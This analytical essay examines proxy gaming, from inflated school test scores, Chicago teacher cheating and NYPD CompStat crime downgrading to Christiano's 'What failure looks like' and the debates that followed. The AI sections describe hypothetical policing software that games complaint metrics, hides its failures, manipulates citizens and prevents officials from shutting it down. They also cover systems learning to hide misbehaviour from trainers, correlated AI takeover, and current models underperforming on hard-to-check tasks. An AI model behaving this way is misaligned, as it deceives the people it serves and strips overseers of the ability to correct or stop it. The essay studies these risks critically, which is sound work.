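Scores on Kentucky's state test rose quickly. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared these gains with results on other tests in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), whose main findings are summarized on the bookseller's site nejlevnejsi-knihy.cz. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test, with no matching gain on NAEP. In mathematics, Kentucky's pupils did improve on NAEP, but only about a quarter as much as on the state test, and no more than pupils in other states. High-school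 students made large gains in reading and mathematics on the state test but no comparable gains on the ACT. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers credited the early gains in their own schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

A richer test, then, did not protect Kentucky from inflated scores, but its pupils did learn. Fourth-graders' NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, though some people suspected that the state had achieved this by leaving out more pupils with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded children with similar children who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.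 The reforms may have needed several years to improve learning, while coaching raised state test scores sooner.

The Texas results were more dramatic, and became known as the "Texas miracle". Students there had to pass the state test to graduate, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared the gains with those on NAEP. To put the two tests on one scale, they measured gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 would move an average pupil past about four in every hundred others, and a gain of 0.5 past about nineteen.

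Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the state test, depending on the racial group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the country as a whole. In fourth-grade mathematics, the NAEP gains were substantial, between 0.25 and 0.43, and well above the national ones, but still smaller than the gains on the state test.

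The state test was also misleading about race. On NAEP in 1998, white fourth-graders in Texas outscored black fourth-graders in reading by a full standard deviation, and the gap had grown slightly since 1994. On the state test the gap was about half as wide and shrinking fast, and the state's education commissioner said that Texas was closing it. Klein and colleagues suggest test preparation as a likely reason, since teachers in low-scoring schools, which tend to have more poor and minority pupils, reported doing more of it. If so, test preparation not only wasted lessons but also misled the people who could have helped black pupils, because the state's figures showed the gap closing.

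Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of these three usually did well on the others, with correlations between school averages of 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement. But the correlation between schools' averages on the state's mathematics test and on the mathematics test the researchers gave was 0.02, which means the two were almost unrelated. These schools came from one part of Texas, and the researchers warn against generalising from them.

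The paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the Texas governor, George W. Bush, was a candidate. As Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* noted, it seemed to contradict another RAND report of that year, which had celebrated the state's NAEP results. A reasonable defence of the Texas scores is that teachers had been told to teach the state's own curriculum and pupils were tested on it, so one would expect larger gains on that test than on a national one. Klein and colleagues respond by asking how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas. The defence might explain a gain somewhat larger than NAEP's, but it is less convincing for a gain two or three times as large, and it cannot easily explain why the racial gap moved in opposite directions on the two tests.

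### Teaching the sample

Koretz later developed a theory of how this happens, which Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, treat as Campbell's law applied to schools. A mathematics exam might test a sample of 40 of the 100 things a pupil should know, and the pupil's score on those 40 is normally a fair guide to the whole. But testing companies reuse question types, partly so that they can compare one year with the next, and teachers learn which 40 to expect. They then move lesson time from the other 60 to these, which Koretz calls reallocation. They may also teach things that are not mathematics, such as how to eliminate obviously wrong multiple-choice answers, which he calls coaching. Both raise scores faster than they raise pupils' knowledge of mathematics, so a better test won't solve the problem for long if teachers can predict its questions.

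Some teachers cheated to raise scores. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers or administrators who had altered answer forms on the Iowa Test, which Chicago's public schools gave to pupils in grades three to seven. They used a computer to search for classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where many pupils had given the same unlikely string of answers. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating also seemed to respond strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

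*Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) describes a check of the method in spring 2002, when the school system retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms the computer had marked as likely cheats. Classrooms it had picked out for good teaching kept their gains, as did classrooms chosen at random. This matters for Winner's argument because it means that a big rise in scores could be genuine, and that someone with the right data could tell whether it was.

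The No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001, extended the Texas approach nationwide. It required every state to test pupils in reading and mathematics, and set a target of 100% proficiency by 2014. Because a school's rating depended on how many pupils reached proficiency, a teacher could gain most by concentrating on the "bubble kids" just below that level. Ho and Polikoff report that some studies found teachers doing this, while others did not find its effects in the scores. Schools did take time from untested subjects. In New York, eighth-grade mathematics scores rose by more than half a standard deviation on the state test between 2005 and 2009, but by less than a tenth on NAEP.

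More recent figures are less alarming. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) finds that state tests still overstated progress between 2009 and 2024, but only by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years on average. An earlier study of 26 states put the difference at about 0.08 for 2003 to 2005. The methods differ, so this may not be a real decline, though one would expect a decline if inflation depends on the stakes, which Congress reduced in 2015. State results are still informative. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per subject and grade in each state, which makes its trends noisy, so a state's scores, once corrected for bias, can sometimes give a better estimate of real progress.

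### The pupils who gained

The tests have also done some good, which makes the evidence against them harder to interpret. Ho and Polikoff conclude that judging schools by scores has often raised average achievement, mainly in mathematics and in the early grades. One of the best-known studies, by Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, compared states that already judged schools this way before No Child Left Behind with states that had to start. The law raised elementary mathematics scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Dee and Jacob measured this on NAEP, so coaching for the state tests can't account for it.

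A study of Texas high schools in the 1990s followed students into adulthood. Students at schools in danger of a "Low Performing" label did better on the test, were later more likely to attend and finish college, and earned more at 25. Higher-performing schools instead improved their ratings by moving weak students into categories exempt from the test, such as special education, and the study found that the rating system harmed students at these schools.

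The same system therefore had opposite effects on different students, apparently depending on what their schools found easiest. A school taught a student when that was the only way to raise the school's score, but sometimes removed her from the count when it could. Exams that students must pass to graduate have less to recommend them. They appear to have no effect on achievement and to lower graduation rates slightly, most of all among black students and students with very low scores. In 2011 the National Research Council reviewed test-based incentives and found that their effects on independent tests were small, and effectively zero in several programmes. Ho and Polikoff are more positive, partly because they could draw on newer studies and partly because they do not consider 0.2 standard deviations small. Even they find that the policies did little to close racial gaps, which was one of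 the main reasons for having them.

A proxy can evidently remain useful after people have begun to game it, which is evidence against the view that Goodhart's law makes targets worthless. It also suggests that Winner's word "self-fulfilling" is too strong. But researchers could see the benefits only because they had NAEP scores or earnings records as well as state test scores. If Congress had started paying teachers for NAEP gains, they would presumably have begun to study NAEP.

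Some proposed remedies try to build this independence into the test. Koretz and a colleague suggested hiding audit questions in the ordinary exam, some on neglected topics and some in unfamiliar formats, so that pupils who had learned only the usual pattern would do badly on them. The economist Derek Neal suggested using one stable exam with no consequences to follow progress, and another to judge schools that would change so much each year that nobody could coach for it. Both proposals take time and money. Exams have little room for extra questions, and test makers often neglect a topic because it is expensive to test.

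The simplest remedy is to lower the stakes. In 2015 Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with a law that directed most intervention at the lowest-scoring 5% of schools. The change came eight years after No Child Left Behind was due for renewal and a year after its deadline for every child to be proficient.

### How organisations come to set their own goals

Schools adapted to a measure that somebody else had imposed on them. Winner makes a larger claim about big organisations, which he thinks can also take control of the people who are supposed to set their goals. Every technology has a purpose when someone designs it, he says. But a large system depends on suppliers, customers and governments that it doesn't control, and so its managers plan, and try to bring these under control as well. Eventually the original purpose may get in the way of growth, and the process by which outsiders set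 new purposes becomes one more source of uncertainty. Managers can then treat the goals as another input to plan for. Winner lists five forms that this takes:

- Firms control their markets. They buy up their suppliers, use their size to dictate prices, or sign long contracts, preferably with the state. Winner takes this from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith.
- They influence the politicians and agencies that regulate them, as railroads, oil companies and public utilities had done. Public bodies do it too, and among his best examples is the Army Corps of Engineers.
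- They look for a mission to suit the capabilities they already have. NASA had put men on the moon and needed something else to do, so it proposed a space shuttle, trips to Mars and colonies on asteroids. Winner sums up the argument behind all of these as "Give the system something to do. Anything."
- They create the needs that they serve, mainly through advertising. He does not call such needs false, since the people who want an automatic garage door opener really do want one. His objection is that the need did not start with them.
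- They discover a crisis that only their own expansion can solve, usually a threat or a shortage. The Department of Defense, for example, could always find a "gap" between American and foreign weapons in whatever area it wanted to build up.

Power companies combined the last two by spending millions to advertise appliances that use a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis. Winner calls this double reverse adaptation. He allows that a shortage may be real. It bothers him, though, that the companies have nearly all the information about it, so outsiders can see the shortage but are in no position to ask about other solutions.

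The SAT may have followed the NASA pattern in a small way. The 2015 law let states use a college entrance exam as their high-school test, and by 2019 half of them were using the SAT, the ACT or both, according to Ho and Polikoff. Neither exam was written for that purpose or matches the states' own curricula. But the states were keen to do this because one exam could now serve two purposes, so it would be unfair to say the testing organisations imposed it on them.

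Winner says the patterns are not universal. Sometimes people still choose an end and then find the means, and sometimes there is a mixture. He hypothesizes that reverse adaptation will matter more as large systems take over more of social life. As a test, he suggests working out how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending fits each description, but he declines to do this himself.

Winner's own examples have a mixed record, and outsiders could still refuse a project. Congress stopped funding the supersonic airliner that Boeing was developing in 1971, despite the jobs at stake in Seattle. NASA got its shuttle but not its trip to Mars.

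These patterns also differ from drift in that people chose them. Someone at the power company approved the advertisements. Winner would answer that it matters little who did, because any intelligent person in that job with the same figures would have to do much the same. This may be true of a manager who would lose her job for refusing, but it comes close to the excuse Winner would not accept from Albert Speer. Congress's vote on the airliner also suggests that people in office had more choice than he allows.

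### Searching by hand

In the school cases, unlike the snowmobile case, people were trying to raise a number. Drilling pupils on familiar questions raises it, so we would expect schools to drill more when the pressure increases. The reports from low-scoring schools in Texas and the cheating in Chicago both fit this.

But schools had no fast way to find out what raised scores. A teacher in Texas saw the state test results once a year, when she was about to get a different class. Trying a new method took weeks of lessons, and she might not be able to tell whether it had worked. Schools copied one another and hired consultants, which over decades amounted to a kind of search, but people had to think of every trick themselves.

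Teachers also had to be willing to cheat. Changing the answers is the easiest way to raise a score, yet most teachers in Chicago apparently never did it. Ellul had written that a machine could make such choices as well as a person could, but in Chicago the choice depended on the teacher's willingness, and the only machine search was the one Jacob and Levitt used to detect cheating.

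## Automated policing: the 2019 account of a society steered by proxies

Part I of Christiano's 2019 post, the "whimper" half, describes what could happen once machines take over the search for tricks that teachers had to do by hand, and no one's conscience limits it. One of his examples is policing. A hypothetical city that uses machine learning to fight crime can't count crimes directly, because many victims never report them, so it counts complaints and asks residents whether they feel safe. Both measures are Christiano's, but the city is added here for illustration.

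### One city, step by step

Besides trial and error, Christiano says one could win Bob's vote by building a model that predicts his behavior and searching it for the best action. Both methods work well for reducing the number of complaints. The police can patrol one district more heavily, send text messages to residents of another, and see within weeks where complaints have fallen. They can't learn from either method how to raise a generation with fewer criminals. For that, they need data, but they also need to know how to interpret it and to understand why people turn to crime and why a given policy should help. Similarly, it is easier to raise people's reported life satisfaction than to help them live good lives.

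Christiano thinks machine learning will widen this gap because it can search far more strategies than people can. A commenter, Tobias Baumann, asked why AI should make matters worse, since organisations already tend to pursue what is easy to measure. Christiano replied that "machine learning" mostly refers to a few techniques that either try many things and do more of what works, or consider many things and do whatever should work best. Both methods suit measurable goals. He agreed that AI need not be limited in this way, but thought that overcoming the limitation would in some sense require solving the alignment problem.

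If the software finds a hundred effective tactics in the time a public meeting takes to agree on one, it will largely determine what the police do, even if residents argue about policing as intelligently as they ever did.

The proxies then stop matching the goals they stood for. At first, the easiest way to cut complaints may well be to prevent crimes, for example by lighting a dark street. Once the police have done the easy things, more of the remaining options will reduce complaints without reducing crime. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, suggested that a system might make the crime report form longer. Christiano expects worse in the end: police who hide their failures, suppress complaints, and manipulate and coerce citizens into a false sense of security. He expects similar changes elsewhere. Companies serve customers while that is the best way to make a profit, and later turn to manipulating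 customers, capturing regulators and stealing. Investors who want to do good with their money end up with advisers who only convince them that they have. Lawmakers get better at seeming to solve problems, and eventually at keeping voters from noticing them.

People will notice some of this and fix it. The city can shorten the form, survey victims of crime, and forbid officers to discourage complaints. Christiano thinks such fixes will work for a while. In December 2021 he explained why on Daniel Filan's podcast, using the example of an employee who cares only about performance reviews. If the manager reviews the work every week, the employee may fake a week's numbers. The manager finds out a week later and starts judging by the month, which stops any fraud that would come to light within a month. Judging results over a longer period fixes every failure that anyone has seen, so it has an excellent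 record, but the frauds that remain are slower or more elaborate than any seen before.

Eventually the city's policing becomes too complicated for officials to repair by reasoning alone, so they use more software to find where the first software is gaming its metrics. The new software must also be trained on something measurable, perhaps the number of irregularities that auditors confirm, and it can game that measure too. Christiano adds that large repairs will eventually meet opposition from "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". For example, if switching the system off would increase complaints, the system could keep them down by preventing the mayor from doing so.

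People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. They really are getting richer, and reported crime is at a record low, though the figures leave out residents whom the police frightened out of complaining. Many people vaguely sense a problem and may vote for reformers, but the reformers don't know what to reform. Educated people disagree, with good arguments on each side, about whether the software's aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals, which look prosperous partly because their systems optimize for looking prosperous.

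### CompStat, a version run by people

New York's police began managing partly by proxy without machine learning. In 1994 the commissioner, William Bratton, introduced CompStat, short for "compare statistics". The department mapped crimes by computer and concentrated on index crime, the serious offences that determine the official crime rate. According to Rutgers' review of *The Crime Numbers Game*, a critical book by John Eterno and Eli Silverman, managers met every two weeks to go over the latest data and assign credit or blame. At least a third of the 515 largest American departments adopted something similar. New York's reported index crime has fallen by almost 80% since 1990.

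Eterno is a retired New York police captain who became a professor of criminal justice, and Silverman is a professor emeritus at John Jay College. In 2008, in cooperation with the officers' union, they sent an anonymous questionnaire to 1,200 retired captains and more senior officers. The New York Times reported in February 2010 that those who had served under CompStat described enormous pressure to downgrade index crimes by recording them as lesser offences. According to *Compstat and Its Enemies*, a Manhattan Institute article that attacks the survey, 157 of the 309 respondents, about half, knew of changes to crime data.

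A larger survey followed in March 2012. Eterno, Verma and Silverman emailed 4,069 retired officers of all ranks and received 1,962 replies (*Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, 2014). They left out people who had retired before 1981 or gave no usable retirement year, and compared the other 1,770 by date of retirement. Officers rated the pressure from their superiors from 1 (least) to 10 (most).

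| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of reports changed to improve the figures | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Pressure to reduce index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade index crime | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report crime accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |
| Pressure to obey legal and constitutional rules | 6.35 | 6.59 | 5.95 |

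Almost a third of the officers who retired before CompStat existed already knew of altered reports. In CompStat's first years the department pressed harder for both low figures and honest ones, and the pressure to downgrade did not rise significantly. The big change came among officers who retired after 2001, when Michael Bloomberg was mayor and, for nearly all of that time, Raymond Kelly was commissioner. The pressure for low figures kept rising while the pressure for accuracy fell back. This fits Christiano's idea that a proxy works at first and later stops tracking what it stands for.

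The survey is weaker evidence on timing than the table suggests. An officer who retired in 2003 would mostly have been describing the 1990s. The oldest retirees had to remember events from thirty years earlier and may have forgotten more. Officers could also have known of a case only secondhand. Nobody asked them what share of all reports had been altered.

Still, the officers were specific about the methods. One described splitting a robbery into a larceny and an assault, which made two misdemeanours. Others had seen a burglary recorded as criminal trespass and a theft as "lost property". Adrian Schoolcraft, a serving officer, secretly recorded supervisors telling whole shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim would come back to the station. The department's internal investigation later confirmed his allegations, but the department kept the findings secret until a reporter obtained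 them.

Eterno and colleagues also cite hospital records, which show that emergency-room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline in assaults. Visits for assaults with firearms rose from 224 to 514. I would not rely much on these numbers. New York had more than 600 murders in 1999, most of them by shooting, so 224 gunshot visits can't be a complete count, and some of the rise may reflect better record-keeping.

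The police department disputed the findings, questioned the method and cited other reviews of CompStat that it thought supported its position. ABC7 New York reported that Kelly dismissed the survey as old news. An article from the Manhattan Institute stresses that the department invests heavily in checking its data and severely punishes commanders who can't explain suspicious figures. The department blamed the cases that did emerge on a few rotten apples. Eterno and Silverman (2012) said in *Recent editorial Policing by the Numbers in The New York Times* that their second survey had disproved this explanation.

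The strongest part of the defence is that crime did fall. Murder, which is hard to reclassify as a lesser offence, also fell by about four-fifths between 1990 and 2012. But the department made the rest of its case hard to believe by refusing to let outsiders check. Mark Pomerantz, a former federal prosecutor who chaired the mayor's own commission on police corruption, asked to see the crime reports. The department refused, Bloomberg backed it, and Pomerantz resigned. In 2011 Kelly appointed three former prosecutors to review the auditing system. Their report came out two years late and did not examine the written complaints, yet it found "egregious" errors persisting in certain precincts. It said that, in the worst light, supervisors there might be complicit.

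So New York had a large real improvement and a corrupted measure of it at the same time, much like the Texas schools. People could also tell that the measure was corrupted, because someone had to tell officers at roll call to turn victims away, and an officer with a recorder could capture it. If software learned that complaints fall when it routes certain callers to a slow queue, nobody would have given that order or felt bad about it.

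### Why the city might not be able to go back

The 2019 post barely explains why people could not come to their senses later and take back control. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, tried to fill the gap with five mechanisms that could produce lock-in.

Competition is the first pressure to keep the software. A police chief who gives it up will see reported crime rise and may lose the job, so each department keeps it even if all would be better off without it. Clarke's real-world example is predictive policing. He says that the algorithms are biased against people of colour, and that departments still use them because software costs less than hiring staff to think about fairness. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that he wasn't sure this was a mistake, since people might on reflection prefer less crime with algorithmic bias to more crime with human bias.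 Clarke accepted this, but added that each adoption sets a precedent for the next, when the systems may be more capable and the harm greater.

The people who profit will also lobby against restrictions, as Facebook did when it spent $17 million on lobbying in the United States in 2019. And it will be unclear whether anything is wrong, because defenders of the software can point to falling complaints, while its critics have only a feeling that the city isn't as good as it might be.

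Competition, lobbying and doubt can delay a repair for a long time, but Clarke's argument needs another reason for the failure to be permanent. One possibility is dependence. After twenty years of automated policing, the city may have closed its police academy and have no detectives left. He compares this with electricity. If researchers found that using electricity would make the distant future worse, people would adjust the grid and try to discredit the research, but they would hardly give it up. Another possibility is that the systems themselves resist. Software that has to minimise complaints by the end of each day might offer better protection to residents who don't file any. A more general system could distract its opponents with other issues, cut funding for research into alternatives, or undermine opposition leaders. Shah thought dependence and resistance were the main reasons to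 expect lock-in.

Clarke supports the mechanisms with three historical precedents, including climate change and the shift to farming. Competition, lobbying and doubt delayed action on climate change until some of the damage was irreversible, although the cause of the irreversibility was physical. Early farmers may have been less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they were more numerous and displaced them. Once the farmers' population had grown and they had lost the skills of hunting and gathering, they couldn't go back. The shift to farming resembles the snowmobile case on a larger scale, and it was a case of drift because nobody was maximising anything except perhaps the next harvest.

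The third precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Each tribe gained by selling land to the British for guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, the British broke land agreements, confiscated more land and fought wars over it. By 1872 they had a large say in the country's future.

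Shah called this a surprisingly good fit, and it does show how a series of bargains, each sensible for the tribe that made it, can cost a people control of its future. But the British had aims of their own and stopped cooperating once they no longer needed to, so the case is better evidence for the danger in Part II of Christiano's post than for the danger of proxies going wrong in Part I. Clarke also chose cases in which lock-in happened. He calls the evidence "far from decisive" and suggests looking for cases in which the same mechanisms were present but lock-in did not happen.

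Part II concerns systems that seek influence. In Part I, the policing software does what its training rewarded, but the city rewarded the wrong thing. In Part II, training happens to produce a system with some other aim, which scores well because good scores keep it in use. Such a system might cut complaints honestly for years, then start seizing resources and defending itself when officials discover some misconduct and try to shut it down. Christiano admits that there isn't a clean line between Parts I and II. He later wrote that he saw the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of "misaligned power-seeking". He thought this was the main way the problem would become locked in, so the slow failure may need something like the sudden one to become permanent.

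### Would people let it get that far?

Several readers of Christiano's post doubted that the scenario was about the future. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and rationality, thought it described a general decline already under way. In his view, machine learning had made an existing problem much worse, and society had little ability left to pursue anything without a short feedback loop. He asked what anyone should do next if this has already happened. CompStat partly supports his view, since the department was chasing its numbers long before the software was any good. But unions, prosecutors, criminologists and reporters were not governed by those numbers and could still investigate and argue. Christiano's scenario reaches its end only when such argument no longer makes a difference.

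Hobson thought people would notice the crude tricks and patch them. For example, software that controls a city's traffic lights and must minimise jams might send drivers round in circles, because a moving car doesn't count as part of a jam. A system that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes before it can learn to hide them, so he expected a series of public scandals that would slow adoption. He thought the remaining errors would be fairly minor, and the systems no less aligned than modern capitalism.

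New York's experience should make one less confident about the patching. Two police unions said publicly in March 2004 that commanders were downgrading crimes, but the prosecutors' report on the auditing system did not come out until 2013. Christiano gives a more direct answer in a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. If trainers catch a system misbehaving and give it a low score, it may learn not to misbehave, or to misbehave only where nobody will notice. Both are consistent with the low score, and he says it is unclear which one training will teach. In the second case, every scandal that Hobson counts on would also train systems to hide their misbehavior.

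Carl Shulman objected that a world only partly out of human control would not last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like the manipulation in Facebook's news feed. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything. At most, he could imagine AI systems taking over some countries while people still governed others. Another commenter replied that a system pursuing the wrong goal might also do so when asked to solve alignment, so it would help only if people could check its solutions.

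Christiano had already granted Shulman that the slow phase might be brief. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy) in 2050, he wrote, it is not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He called his closing sentence, about spreading through the stars, the most misleading.

### Can software cheat an audit it never trained on?

The most thorough criticism came from Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. He found it strange that so many people accepted such an exceptional claim based on half a blog post and Clarke's follow-up. Ngo argued that new technologies usually do more good than harm and that people usually restrict the harmful uses, so an unprecedented harm should meet unprecedented resistance. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* also asks for a historical precedent.

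He also doubted that narrow software could do what Christiano described. To stop surveys from revealing its failures, a policing system would need enough general intelligence to foresee the surveys, plan over years and outwit people trying to expose it. A system that intelligent should also be able to understand a vague instruction like "keep people safe", so nobody would need to train it on complaints.

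Ngo also thought that public institutions were almost immune to over-optimization, and he would have been happy if public opinion had any reasonable ability to change the police. He asked what would make a police department give software enough power to deceive and coerce people against the department's own wishes. But in New York the pressure came from a meeting every couple of weeks and a commander's hopes of promotion, not from voters who read every statute, and it was enough to get thousands of officers working towards a number. Ngo's argument is a better reason to think departments would be slow to give the software power than to think they would never do it.

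Christiano replied that Ngo had misread him. The systems in Part I, he explained, could understand the world in detail and were not narrow software. The trial and error came from people, who choose among systems by their results without understanding how the systems work. He also disagreed with Ngo that the simple goals would all cancel out, because those who pursue measurable goals tend to succeed and so control a growing share of resources. Ngo then added a note to his essay saying that he had apparently misunderstood the argument and no longer fully endorsed that part.

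They continued to disagree on a more specific point. Ngo distinguished measurements cheap enough to train a system on from slower, more expensive ones that can be used to check whether it is doing a good job. The city might train its software on daily complaints and check it with a careful yearly study of victims. Because the study was never used in training, the software would not have learned to fool it. Ngo expected whole academic disciplines to spend years examining the most powerful systems, far more scrutiny than any single piece of training data gets.

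NAEP played this role for the Texas schools, and it worked there because nobody's pay depended on the results. Christiano doubted that the yearly study would stay independent. If it turned out badly, the city would retrain the software or buy another system until the study turned out well, so the city would be using the study to select systems too. He also thought that a system that had learned to look good over a month might go on to look good over a year without further training. Ngo replied that selecting on yearly results is too slow to be a strong force, and that systems would more naturally learn to follow instructions than to please whoever was grading them.

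Ngo seems right that an expensive, independent check is much harder to game than the measure it checks, as long as people keep it independent. They might not, because a mayor who has an honest annual study of crime will be tempted to reward the police when its results improve.

### Christiano's later versions

In 2021 Christiano wrote a longer story in which society handles the problem better than he expected it to in reality, and still fails. Drones become able to do harm that nobody can trace to a legally responsible person. Every city then needs automated defences, because drones would steal, kidnap and extort in any city without them. New rules bring many more cameras and complicated records, which let people trace attacks to whoever is responsible. The rules work, but no one understands how. At first, watchdog systems trained to spot danger can explain why a particular development should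 worry people. Later, some software flags every factory as dangerous and other software flags none, and people cannot tell which to believe. Eventually machines take over the cameras and the records, and every report after that is perfect. He put the story at the unlikely end of what he expected, partly because he thought people would have more time to solve the problem and would make more progress.

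In the interview with Filan later that year, he said his default expectation was that the world would "gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to someone who is very rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever seems to come of them, and who can't find out whom to hold accountable. He expected this quiet version mainly because he didn't expect people to push back very hard, and if they did, he thought there might be violent conflict instead. The word "drift" is also Winner's, but it describes only the people here. In Winner's account nobody is steering, whereas Christiano's rich man has subordinates who are all going somewhere. (A 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment describes a similar loss of influence that doesn't depend on disobedient subordinates.)

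Christiano returns to policing in his talk on takeover. He assumes that AI systems will by then be running factories, trading, writing most software and doing most of the monitoring of other AI systems, including ordinary law enforcement. As long as most of them behave, a single bad one poses little danger, because the others will stop it or report it. But if developers have trained them all in much the same way, they may share a fault. Each would then behave well while misbehaviour was sure to fail, and all might stop behaving at about the same time, for instance during a war, when people were least able to respond. He called this plausible but far from certain, with a probability in the tens of percent. The scenario is closer to Part II of the 2019 account than to Part I, although the systems could reach that point by learning to protect their scores.

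AI systems now in use provide some evidence about the first step of the 2019 argument, the gap between goals that are easy and hard to measure. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes current systems' misbehaviour mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. Developers have tried to counter this, for example by training models to have a good character, but the problem remains. On tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing, the systems often seem hardly to try. This is one safety researcher's judgement, based partly on impressions from working with the systems, and it doesn't show that anyone is losing control. But it does count against Ngo's hope that more general systems would learn vague goals about as easily as measurable ones.

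## Dantzig's diet: when pushing a proxy does harm and when it is corrected

Christiano's automated city is hypothetical, but in the early 1950s the American mathematician George Dantzig wrote a real computer program to optimize his own diet. He wanted to lose weight. By his own account, the program's optimal diet included 500 gallons of vinegar, which would have weighed nearly two tonnes.

### Vinegar, bouillon, bran

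Dantzig worked on planning for the Air Force during the Second World War. In *George Dantzig*, an interview published by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, he recalled that planners then had no way to calculate the best plan. They followed ground rules instead, and a big plan might have hundreds. A typical rule was to ask General Arnold which alternative he preferred. In 1947 Dantzig replaced these rules with a single quantity to maximize or minimize. He also invented the simplex method, which finds the best plan for linear programs, problems in which the goal and the limits are all weighted sums.

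The first large test of the method was also about food. In 1945 the economist George Stigler had looked for the cheapest way to meet nine nutritional requirements from a list of 77 foods. Nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days finding the exact answer, $39.69 a year, which was only 24 cents less than Stigler had found by trial. The low-cost diets that professional dietitians drew up cost two or three times as much, because the dietitians allowed for taste, variety and custom. Stigler stressed that nobody was recommending his diet.

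Dantzig described his diet in a 1990 essay, "The Diet Problem", which the economist Timothy Taylor quotes at length in Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025). His doctor had told him to lose weight. Dantzig thought the trouble with diets was hunger, so he decided to maximize the feeling of fullness while eating fewer than 1,500 calories a day. Food tables don't list fullness, so he used a proxy, a food's weight minus the weight of its water. He punched data on more than 500 foods into cards, ran them through an IBM 701 at the RAND Corporation, and told his wife Anne to cook whatever came out.

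The diet included the vinegar because the data wrongly listed it as a weak acid containing no water, so all of its weight counted towards fullness. Because the program was linear, the five-hundredth gallon counted as much as the first. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and took it off the list. The next day's diet contained 200 bouillon cubes. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a limit of three cubes a day.

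The computer's next menu included two pounds of bran a day, and Anne doubted that Dantzig would make it to the hospital. He limited the bran, and the computer replaced it with two pounds of blackstrap molasses, which has similar nutrients. Anne got tired of the game and designed her own diet, using some good ideas from the computer's menus. Dantzig lost 22 pounds on it.

Dantzig's memory of the amounts varied. In the INFORMS interview, the vinegar came to "a couple of gallons", and he started with five bouillon cubes, for which the limit was two. The 500 gallons may be an exaggeration, but in both versions the program went from one absurd food to another until Anne stopped it.

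Every limit Dantzig added was a ground rule of the kind he had abolished in 1947, and he needed his own palate, a doctor and his wife to supply them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare missing limits like these to the gaps in an incomplete contract. A buyer who orders a hundred pounds of peas for next Tuesday does not write down that the peas must not be rotten, because custom and the courts will fill that in. Similarly, Dantzig's doctor had not set a limit on salt because he relied on his patient's good sense. They argue that designers of AI systems will routinely leave such gaps, however careful they are, and that AI systems lack the surrounding institutions that fill them for people.

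### An argument from the vinegar

A critic on LessWrong used Dantzig's diet as evidence against the 2019 scenario. The critic argued that whenever people invent a new way of solving problems, they try it on everything, soon notice where it doesn't work, and stop using it there. Somebody in 1950 could have worried that people would forget love, honour and justice in an era of algorithms, because nobody could reduce them to arithmetic. Instead, people used computers for problems they wanted solved and went on caring about the rest. On this argument, Christiano would have to explain why machine learning should be different.

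The critic had two further doubts. Companies had put a lot of machine learning to use by the end of the 2010s, yet there was no obvious sign of the scenario. Machine learning also favours many tasks for reasons other than measurability, such as having a great deal of data, so it wasn't clear why measurability should be the difference that matters.

One reply was that the scenario concerns a world in which AI runs a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, which has no precedent. This answers the objection, but it also means the past can't provide much evidence for the scenario. The reply to the doubt about measurability was that AI would probably overcome its other weaknesses, and that its difficulty in learning to do what people mean was the most likely to remain.

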